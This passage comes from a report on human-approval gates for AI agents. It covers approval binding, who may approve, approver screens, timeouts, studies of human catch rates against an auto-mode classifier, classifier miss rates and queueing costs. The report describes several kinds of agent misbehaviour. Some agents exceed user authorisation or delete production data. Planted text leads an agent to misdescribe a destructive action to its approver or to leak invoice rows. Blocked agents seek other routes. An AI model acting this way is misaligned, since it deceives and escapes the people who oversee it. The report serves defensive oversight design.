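| An expiry time | The agent uses Monday's approval on Friday, when the leak is no longer a reason |
| A single use | One approval lets the agent change the password again and again |

An action's arguments are the easiest details to leave out of an approval. In the McGuinness draft, an approval by default covers one agent, action and target, including any properties listed under them. It covers details in the separate `context` object only if the decision point has marked them as relevant. The example therefore lists the 24-hour overlap among the action's properties. If the company had put it in `context` without marking it, the approval would have covered a rotation with any overlap, including none.

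Fatmi ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole action. The gate first puts the action into a standard form, so reordering a call's fields doesn't change the hash, but changing an argument does. In his own tests, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse an authorisation for a different action succeeded.

In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), the target system describes the action. A payment processor, for example, signs a statement that somebody wants to send £5,000 to a named company. The agent passes the statement on unchanged, an authorization server obtains the approval, and the agent returns with a short-lived token that is valid only for that payment. This would suit a company that cannot put its own gate in front of another firm's system. The processor's required checks cover who issued the token, when it expires and which operation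 it authorises, but not whether policy has changed since the approval. Unless the processor adds that check, the token's short lifetime is the main protection against a stale approval. This proposal is also an individual Internet-Draft, dated 3 May 2026, and lapses on 4 November 2026 unless renewed.

The three drafts differ most on whether an approval should be limited to a single use. Saha requires this limit so that one human decision cannot authorise repeated actions. Rosomakho recommends it for operations that are high-impact or that do further harm when repeated. McGuinness expects most approvals to cover a whole class of later actions, and in one of his examples a single approval lets an agent use a set of customer-database tools for seven days. He writes that broad approvals reduce the number of approval rounds for busy agents by orders of magnitude. This is plausible, but he gives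 no measurements. Even his narrow default would let the agent in the example repeat the same rotation until 03:01.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, takes a middle course. It accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each names a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and advises against approving every future operation of a type. At the payments company, a standing approval to restart one named service for one night seems reasonable. Rotations and large refunds should need a new approval each time, and an operator who adopts the AuthZEN draft has to add that restriction.

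### Who may approve, and when one person is not enough

Separation of duties means that the person who requests an action does not also approve it. An agent therefore should not approve its own call. The engineer who gave the agent its task is also a poor choice of approver, because she may share any mistaken assumption behind the action.

McGuinness requires the approval service to check whether an approver is eligible before it reports an approval. The checks include self-approval, ownership of the resource and conflicts of interest, and they apply equally to automated approvers. A decision by an ineligible person counts only if company policy explicitly allows the exception and records it. That exception will be tempting at half past two in the morning, when the only engineer awake may be the one who started the agent. The draft's minimum contents for an approval record omit the approver's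 identity, so the company should add it.

Saha enforces the separation through credentials. One role can request decisions and report results, another can approve and deny, and no single credential may hold both roles. But the second role can also operate the kill switch and reload the policy, so someone who can approve a rotation could also remove the rule that required approval. Saha requires at least two roles, and the payments company would do well to add a third for policy changes.

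For some actions, one approver may not be enough. AWS lists approval by several reviewers as an option for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. The McGuinness draft allows for this, because a task can show which of several approval steps it has reached, such as a manager's review followed by the resource owner's. In AADP, the first approval settles the request and the gate rejects a second one, so a company that wants two signatures must collect both before marking the request as approved.

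A second approver who is as good as the first adds less accuracy, because the first has already caught some of the errors. For the hypothetical $2,000 refund in the cost calculation, an approver who catches half the errors saves $10 on average. A second who also catches half, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, saves another $5. If each catches only 13.6%, the second saves about $2.35, less than the $3 a review costs. The second may save even less in practice, because someone who can see that a colleague has already approved may look less carefully.

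The better reason to require two approvers is that a stolen account or a dishonest employee can't release the action alone. This matters when replacing the company's most powerful keys or adding a new payout account. The protection works only if the two approvers use separate accounts and neither can approve on the other's behalf.

### Proving who the approver is

Two established login mechanisms look similar to step-up approval. Both belong to the OAuth family of standards, which let a program act on a user's account without knowing the password.

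Step-up approval takes its name from OAuth step-up authentication, which requires a stronger or more recent login. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask a login provider to contact the user separately, for example on a phone, and wait for the answer. According to McGuinness, a successful CIBA exchange shows that the user is present and consents, and ends with the provider issuing a token.

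Neither mechanism determines whether the rotation should go ahead. The agent already holds a valid identity, and a fresh login by the engineer who started it would only confirm who she is. Her login would give the gate no information about the move the database team had begun at 02:40. The Rosomakho draft similarly distinguishes authenticating a user again from authorising one transaction, and adds that the approver may be someone other than the user the agent acts for.

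The AuthZEN draft profile differs less sharply from CIBA than from step-up authentication, because CIBA also collects consent. The OpenID Foundation describes CIBA more broadly, as a standard for authorisation and approval across devices, and presents the draft profile as its counterpart for policy decisions. The clearest difference is that CIBA produces a token the application can use, whereas an approval under the draft only becomes an input to another policy check.

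The mechanisms also work well together. The company can require a fresh login from the security engineer before it accepts her approval, so a thief with her unlocked laptop cannot approve the rotation. The gate then re-evaluates the action as usual.

### What the approver must be shown

An approval covers the action that the gate holds, so the approver has to see that action and not the agent's account of it. Rosomakho forbids the client and the authorization server from relying on an unprotected description supplied by the agent. For example, planted text could lead the agent to describe immediately destroying the old password as "routine rotation, no downtime expected", and the engineer would approve that description without seeing what the call would do.

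AWS warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data the agent relied on and the likely consequences, arranged so that the main factors stand out. Reviewers should be able to see all of this in the same authenticated interface they use to approve or deny the action.

The two demands are compatible if the screen keeps the sources apart. For the rotation, the top of the screen could give the facts that the gate and the company's own systems hold:

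- Replace the password of the production payments database.
- The old password stays valid for 24 hours.
- Fourteen services use it.
- The ops agent requested the change at 02:10.

The log line would appear below that, fetched directly from the log system with the leaked password masked, followed by the agent's reasoning, labelled as the agent's. The label will not stop a persuasive explanation from influencing the engineer, but she can at least compare the explanation with facts the agent did not write.

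Saha requires the gate to check an action against its fixed limits before requesting a person's approval, so nobody spends time reviewing a rotation that policy forbids.

### What happens if nobody answers

Every held action needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. The gate can then deny the action, keep it waiting or pass the request to someone else. AWS lists the lack of a time limit as a common mistake because the agent's work stalls indefinitely without one.

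If nobody answers before the deadline, the usual default is denial, which is right for most actions. A refund that nobody approves tonight can go out tomorrow. Under AADP, an approval that arrives after the deadline has no effect, so an engineer who clicks on an old notification cannot trigger a forgotten action. An expired task also stays expired in the AuthZEN draft. If the action is still needed, the agent proposes it again and the gate evaluates it under current rules.

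For the leaked password, however, denial is also risky, because the rotation does not run and anyone who has read the log can still log in to the database. The request should therefore go to a second approver well before the deadline, and then to a manager. If all of them are asleep, the gate still blocks the rotation, but it should raise an alarm that wakes somebody.

The substitute has to meet the same eligibility rules as the first approver. If the request goes to whoever responds first, the engineer who started the agent may be the one who approves its action. The request should also show how long it has been waiting, since the facts on the screen may be out of date.

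Longer waits suit actions that can be delayed without harm, such as deleting old test records. The task handle makes them practical because the agent does not have to stay idle. But a person who approves after two days is judging a proposal based on two-day-old information, and re-evaluation will catch only the changes the gate can detect. A long wait therefore needs a time limit, and the agent should check that its reasons still hold before it acts.

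If the enforcement point cannot find out whether anyone has approved the rotation, for instance because the approval service is down, McGuinness recommends that it fail closed, so the rotation does not run. That protects the database from an unapproved change, but it also means that a failure of the approval service can stop an urgent repair.

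## Do people catch the dangerous action when they are asked?

Tying an approval to one exact action achieves little if the approver clicks without reading. A few controlled studies have measured how often people stop an agent's bad actions, with results ranging from about one in seven to three in four. The lowest figure comes from the largest study, where bad actions were also rarest.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

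By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve each command. In its newer auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges each proposed action instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

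Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

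Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in people's attention as they answer many requests is called *approval fatigue*.

The 13.6% rate may not hold outside this test. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result a week before making that product the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose by approving an action, especially if they assumed the test environment was disposable. A developer looking at her own production database would probably be more careful. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. The rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower, though somewhat higher seems more likely.

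Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result has two possible explanations. One tester in seven may read every prompt and would catch nearly every such command, or all of them may read about one prompt in seven. A company could deal with the first case by choosing its approvers well, but in the second it would have to change the prompts or the workload.

The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison doesn't measure how much harmless work each side would have stopped.

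Still, none of this easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. The rate early in the sessions matters as much as the decline, because even testers who were still fairly fresh approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

### How people approve in daily use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

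A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves those 99. Override rates for hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Doctors override many of these warnings, but many are irrelevant to the patient, so an override can reflect carelessness or good judgement.

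Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. This shows that they are willing to say no to the agent, but the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous actions, since a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design.

The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

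Incident reports show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files to problems with user review. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

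This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode (these counts are invented). The 6.3% rate in manual mode would then mean 63 harmful sessions, and the 2.4% rate in auto mode would mean 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower rate. Users also choose their mode, and cautious people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish it.

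### What the classifier misses

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on what people test it with:

| Source | Actions that it should have blocked | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier report | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, earlier report | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
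| Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

The 52 real actions came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

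Anthropic attributes some of these misses to the classifier's design. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither those explanations nor text planted in a web page can sway it. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first has blocked. The second stage reduces wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but raises the misses on the 52 real actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it.

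The highest miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. Its 128 prompts covered routine operations work in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to block 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation according to a reference judgement (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts as 115 missed and 27 caught.

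Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. That seems right, because their test counts any unauthorized action the classifier allows as a miss, and unauthorized actions are a broader category than damaging ones. They tested the early April 2026 version of the classifier. No people reviewed the same actions, so nobody knows whether a human approver would have done better.

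But the result limits what we can conclude from the 89% figure. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier is good at those. An operations agent's mistakes will often look more like the ambiguous cases, such as restarting the wrong one of two services with similar names.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about the classifier, because the company's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with the permission checks bypassed.

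### Why other studies find better reviewers

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

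Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

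Even with the worst screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies differed in both the actions and the situation. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, and they only had to review them. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous prompt among dozens of ordinary ones. An approver at a payments company is in a position much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

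In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Whether to block some of them was a matter of taste, though. Only 4 of 34 people objected to letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 22 refused to let it read private messages.

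Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the visible checks. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects of this kind. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in Python was associated with better results, but experience with agents was not.

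This study examined code review rather than approval prompts, but it illustrates *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of examining the evidence. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first request. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a related failure among people watching agents operate websites. Some participants looked only at the item the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims on the others. A split screen also made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

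### Fewer requests, with more in each

Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue and is worth doing. But if the early-session rate in Anthropic's experiment is a guide, removing fatigue entirely would raise the catch rate to only about 17%.

Yan's results also give little evidence that a shorter queue is enough. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other 10 to the user. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fatigue could still cause people to miss dangerous actions in longer queues. The result suggests only that people don't automatically spend the time they save on reading the remaining requests.

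A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had explicitly approved 133. Writing an "ask" rule feels cautious, but it only postpones the decision until a prompt appears, and the person will probably approve it.

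The payments company's policy writers should therefore use allow and deny rules wherever they can, and hold an action only when a person has something to contribute to the decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends that managers count the remaining supervision as work and leave time for it, since most of the developers found it demanding even when their overall workload fell.

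Asking for approval less often leaves time for better requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, replacing the short description with a screen built around the consequence more than halved unsafe approvals, while the median decision took about twice as long. At those speeds, 200 short prompts take 54 minutes and 20 full ones take 11 minutes. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether organising the facts around the consequence helps further is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen that did so performed 7.9 points better than the one that only gave the facts, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Each screen had only 20 users, and the analysis was exploratory.

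For some actions, an approver can see the consequences before deciding. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that runs each shell command in an isolated container, records what changes, and lets an AI approver decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. On a benchmark of risky development tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command called, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The same record of changes would presumably also help a human approver. It could show the security engineer what a restart script does, for example. It can't help with a refund, because the company can't test a payment without sending the money.

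### Approving the plan

On the night of the double charges, the finance approver could approve or reject one plan instead of several hundred refunds. The plan might be to refund each customer on a list once, for the amount of the duplicate charge, to the card that paid. She could check that against the logs and consider whether the whole approach makes sense. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

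No comparable experiment has measured how many dangerous plans people catch, so the case for plan approval rests mostly on plausibility. The agent may also depart from the approved plan. In the invoice scenario, the user stated the restriction at the start, and the agent broke it several steps later. Approving a plan protects the company only if the gate turns the plan into limits it can enforce, in this case a list of payment numbers, one refund for each, and a maximum total. Any refund outside those limits then needs a new decision.

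### Planted test requests

A company can measure its approvers' catch rate by occasionally showing them a request they should refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did. Airports test X-ray screeners the same way, using software that sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into a scan. Without such tests, the company has to guess the catch rate it uses to calculate the cost of a hold.

The gate must block a planted request whatever the approver answers, and she should not be able to recognise it by its form. The company also needs a fair number of tests. If an approver refuses 10 of 20 planted requests, her true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so pooling a team's results makes more sense than ranking individuals.

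It is less clear whether the tests also improve attention, because the only evidence here is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. If that effect is real, a planted request would sharpen attention only briefly, and the company would have to repeat it often. But the samples are very small, and programmers who had already seen the agent visibly fail did no better overall than those who had not (40% against 39%).

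### A classifier first, and a person for the remainder

One possible response to the figures from Anthropic's experiment is to have a classifier approve routine actions and send the rest to a person. How well this works depends on which actions the classifier sends and what the person is allowed to do with them.

Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would have caught few of the dangerous ones. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 137 of those it blocked, about 15%. Adding their review would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People did worst on the commands where the company would need them most, and the reason may be that the commands a model misses also look ordinary to a person.

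Alternatively, the person could see what the classifier has blocked and be allowed to overrule it. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped. They might have looked harder if the screen had told them about the block, but the results from Yan's second group give reason for doubt. The model in that group passed ten actions to the users, the seven overreaching ones and three that the task required, and the users approved 46% of the overreaching ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped every overreaching action, but also three of the 11 required actions.

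A person adds more where the checker lacks information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete. It did so in eight of 240 test cases. They suggest sending such cases to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing, so that she knows what to find out. For example, the finance approver, unlike the gate, can call the customer who asked for a refund to a new account.

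In Claude Code, by contrast, an agent whose action is blocked receives the refusal and looks for another way, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approvals. In the earlier report, Anthropic presents this as a safeguard against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. The fallback brings in a person, but she then has to judge a series of requests from an agent that has just tried several things the classifier had flagged as dangerous. If the agent can move money, it would be safer to halt it and have somebody find out why it was blocked. Some actions should not be allowed through any such fallback, and Claude Code now has a category of hard denies, including sending secrets to an outside destination, that its classifier is designed never to approve. A user can still run such an action by leaving auto mode.

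### Production changes

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier report, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems.

The advice conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because the experiment measured people who were clicking through prompts while doing something else, and the advice concerns someone who sits down to examine one important change. That more careful review probably catches much more, but none of these studies measured it, so the advice rests on judgement. The advice also fails if the company treats a production change as one more prompt in the queue.

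Nearly everything the payments company's agent does, apart from reading logs, is a production change. A classifier can screen all of it and block what looks wrong. When the agent proposes a credential rotation, the security engineer should treat the request as a separate task, with the log open and enough time to check which services use the password. If the company runs the agent on Claude Code, an administrator who wants manual review must make it the default or switch auto mode off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

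## What does the gate cost in availability?

A gate can delay an agent's work in three ways. The automatic check usually takes milliseconds. If a person has to approve the action, that takes minutes or hours. And if the gate breaks, it can stop all work until someone repairs it. These delays need separate estimates because faster software won't shorten a queue of unanswered approvals, and a crashed gate stays down however many approvers there are.

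### The delay of an automatic check

A gate can quickly compare an action with written rules if it already has the rules and facts it needs. *aiAuthZ*, Tallam's architecture, *AgentWall* (2026) and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) all do this in well under a millisecond.

The delay grows when the gate has to consult something else first. The gate in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) can query a cloud service for each decision. The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) collects facts about the target, has several small programs assess the action independently, and then issues a credential valid only for that action. Checks that interpret text, such as the language model that judges prompts in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), are often slower still.

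| Design | What the check involved | Delay | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Rules only | Under 0.01 ms | Reference implementation |
| *aiAuthZ* | Rules and two encrypted database writes | 0.006–0.030 ms | Range across the models tested |
| *UPA* | Rules only | 0.038 ms (mean) | One sample policy |
| *AgentWall* | Rules only | 0.198 ms (mean) | A handful of calls on a Mac |
| *Before the Tool Call* | Cloud service | 53 ms (median) | 1,000 requests, without the client's network trip |
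| He and Yu | Facts, several assessments, credential | 58.3 ms (mean), 171.3 ms (99th percentile) | 10,000 synthetic actions in a simulated cloud |
| *Before the Tool Call* | Local check in Python | 174 ms (median) | 1,000 requests |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Language model | 150–500 ms | Small benchmarks on an 8-core machine |
| *UPA* | Rules and a personal-data scanner | 2,399 ms (mean) | The same sample policy |

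The developers measured their own designs on different hardware and counted different things, so the table is useful for orders of magnitude but not for ranking the designs. The local check in *Before the Tool Call* took longer than the cloud service because running a separate Python process added overhead. The last row is especially rough because the mean fell to 1,917 milliseconds when the *UPA* test added a second scanner, and more scanning should not take less time. Warm-up or caching probably explains the difference, and the paper calls the combined result preliminary.

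Surapani and colleagues estimate that a multistep workflow makes dozens to hundreds of tool calls. Over 200 calls, a delay of 0.2 milliseconds per call adds up to 0.04 seconds, 58 milliseconds to about 12 seconds, and 2.4 seconds to 8 minutes. Tallam estimates that an agent's action already takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, so only the slow checks would be noticeable. The payments company has no reason to run a personal-data scanner on a service restart, but it may need one on outgoing email.

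Surapani and colleagues discuss this kind of sorting, with a light check for low-risk calls and a full one for the rest. They also point out that an attacker who gets the agent to propose many borderline calls could overload the full check.

Another way to shorten the wait is to get approval before the action is due. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 4,800 writes of small files to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. When the action is due, a local gate checks that it still matches the pass and marks the pass as used. Half of the writes already had a pass when they were due, and the pass for the other half was requested only then. The approval service was a program on a four-processor virtual machine, and no person reviewed anything.

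| Writes handled at once | Last step, pass requested then (95th percentile) | Last step, pass ready (95th percentile) | Whole process, pass requested then (mean) | Whole process, pass ready (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Having the pass ready kept the last step at about 10 milliseconds under every load, but the whole process took much longer. Much of the extra time came from the test preparing a batch of 160 passes before it sent the first write. In one write that Wang breaks down, waiting and test overhead took 1,162 of the 1,295 milliseconds, and preparing the pass took 7.

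Early approval therefore suits work that has to wait anyway. If finance approves a fixed list of refunds at night for payment at nine in the morning, the passes can be ready by then. An agent that chooses its next refund from what it has just read can't prepare a pass in advance, because the refund hasn't been chosen yet. The last check also relies on the gate's local copy of the policy, and Wang warns that the pass and the copy can match while both are out of date. In the credential example, the gate wouldn't apply the database team's new ban on rotations until somebody updated the copy.

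The 334 milliseconds in the last row came partly from writes competing for the same approval service. Human approvers get overloaded much sooner.

### The wait for a person

Suppose the gate holds 100 actions an hour and each takes 3 minutes to review. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, which takes up all of five reviewers' time. Because the holds arrive irregularly, the queue sometimes runs empty and reviewers sit idle. They have no spare time to make up those minutes later, so in the long run the backlog keeps growing.

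The standard M/M/c queueing model gives an estimate of the wait for larger teams. It assumes that holds arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and that review times vary widely around their mean, following an exponential distribution. All reviewers share one queue, take the oldest request first and never take a break, and no request expires. With N reviewers, the mean wait in hours is

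W = B / (20 × N − 100).

Here 20 is the number of reviews one person completes in an hour, 100 is the number of holds, and B is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a hold arrives. B comes from the Erlang C formula, originally developed for telephone exchanges:

B = T / (S + T), where T = (5^N / N!) × N / (N − 5) and S = 1 + 5 + 5²/2! + … + 5^(N−1)/(N−1)!

The 5 is the workload, measured in reviewers. For a team of six, T is 130.2 and S is 91.4, so B is 0.59 and the mean wait is 0.029 hours, or about 1.8 minutes.

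| Reviewers | Time spent reviewing | Holds that have to wait | Mean wait | Holds that wait over 5 minutes | Cost per review at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit | Eventually all | $3.00 |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1.8 minutes | 11% | $3.60 |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds | 1.2% | $4.20 |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds | 0.1% | $4.80 |

The review itself adds another 3 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as the mean automatic decision in He and Yu's prototype. They left human approval out of their speed comparison because it takes so much longer.

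The hourly wage is invented, but the last column affects the earlier calculation of when a hold is worth its cost. That calculation used $3, which is right only if reviewers are never idle. With eight reviewers, asking an approver who catches half the errors is worthwhile only for refunds above $960, rather than $600. Covering one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so six seats need about 25 people and eight need about 34, before holidays and illness.

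When a team is near its limit, a small increase in review time or in the number of holds can overload it. Six reviewers can't keep up if reviews take 4 minutes. Giving approvers more to read could lengthen reviews, but in the experiments they caught more unsafe actions when the screen did so. Twenty more holds an hour would also overload the six reviewers, and an attacker who can make the agent propose borderline actions could cause that increase.

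Splitting the team also lengthens the wait. If three people in finance review half the holds and three in security review the other half, the mean wait rises from 1.8 to 4.2 minutes, because one group may be idle while the other has a queue. The company may have to accept the longer wait, since finance staff can't judge a credential rotation.

The model's least realistic assumption for agents is that holds arrive independently, because a single fault can produce hundreds. If 300 extra refunds arrive at once, six reviewers, who have spare capacity for 20 an hour, need about 15 hours to clear the backlog. Eight reviewers need five. Approving the refunds as one list, with limits that the gate enforces, would avoid most of this queue.

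Review may also be the largest running cost of some agents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* says that for a task such as banking customer service, the fees for running the model "frequently" make up 20 to 25% of variable run costs, and human oversight makes up 70 to 75%. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites the oversight figure in a way that suggests McKinsey measured one agent, but McKinsey names no bank, sample or method. The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total is lower.

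If McKinsey's figure is about right, halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third. Whether this is a good idea depends on how many losses those reviews prevent, which the figure doesn't cover. Pan adds that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene there.

### When the gate itself is down

Suppose the payment processor works 99.9% of the time and so does the gate. If they fail independently and a refund needs both, the agent can send refunds for

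0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001,

or about 99.8% of the time. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so refunds are unavailable for about 86 of them, compared with 43 if they depended on the processor alone. The extra downtime affects only work that goes through the gate. Customers can still pay at the checkout, and finance can send refunds by hand if it has its own access to the processor.

If the two failures never overlapped, the total would be 86.4 minutes, almost the same as if they were independent. If they always coincided, the total would be only 43 minutes, but the agent would then be unavailable during every processor outage, when the company may need it for the repair.

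A gate usually has several parts. If the refund also needs a policy store and an approval service, each up 99.9% of the time, at least one of the four is down for nearly three hours in 30 days. In theory, if the company runs two copies of a component, needs only one, and the copies fail independently, both would be down at once for less than 3 seconds a month. He and Yu run three copies of each online part of their gate, in separate data-centre zones. But all copies normally use the same rules, so one faulty policy update can break every copy at once.

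### Outages that safeguards prolonged

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted about seven hours, according to Data Center Dynamics. Facebook (2021) reports that a maintenance command meant to measure capacity on the network linking its data centres disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through, so in effect the gate failed open. Johnny Young, a former IBM security expert, told Communications of the ACM he found it alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure.

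Another safeguard then made things worse. The servers that direct browsers to Facebook withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres. That makes sense when one location has a fault, but this time all the servers lost contact and withdrew together.

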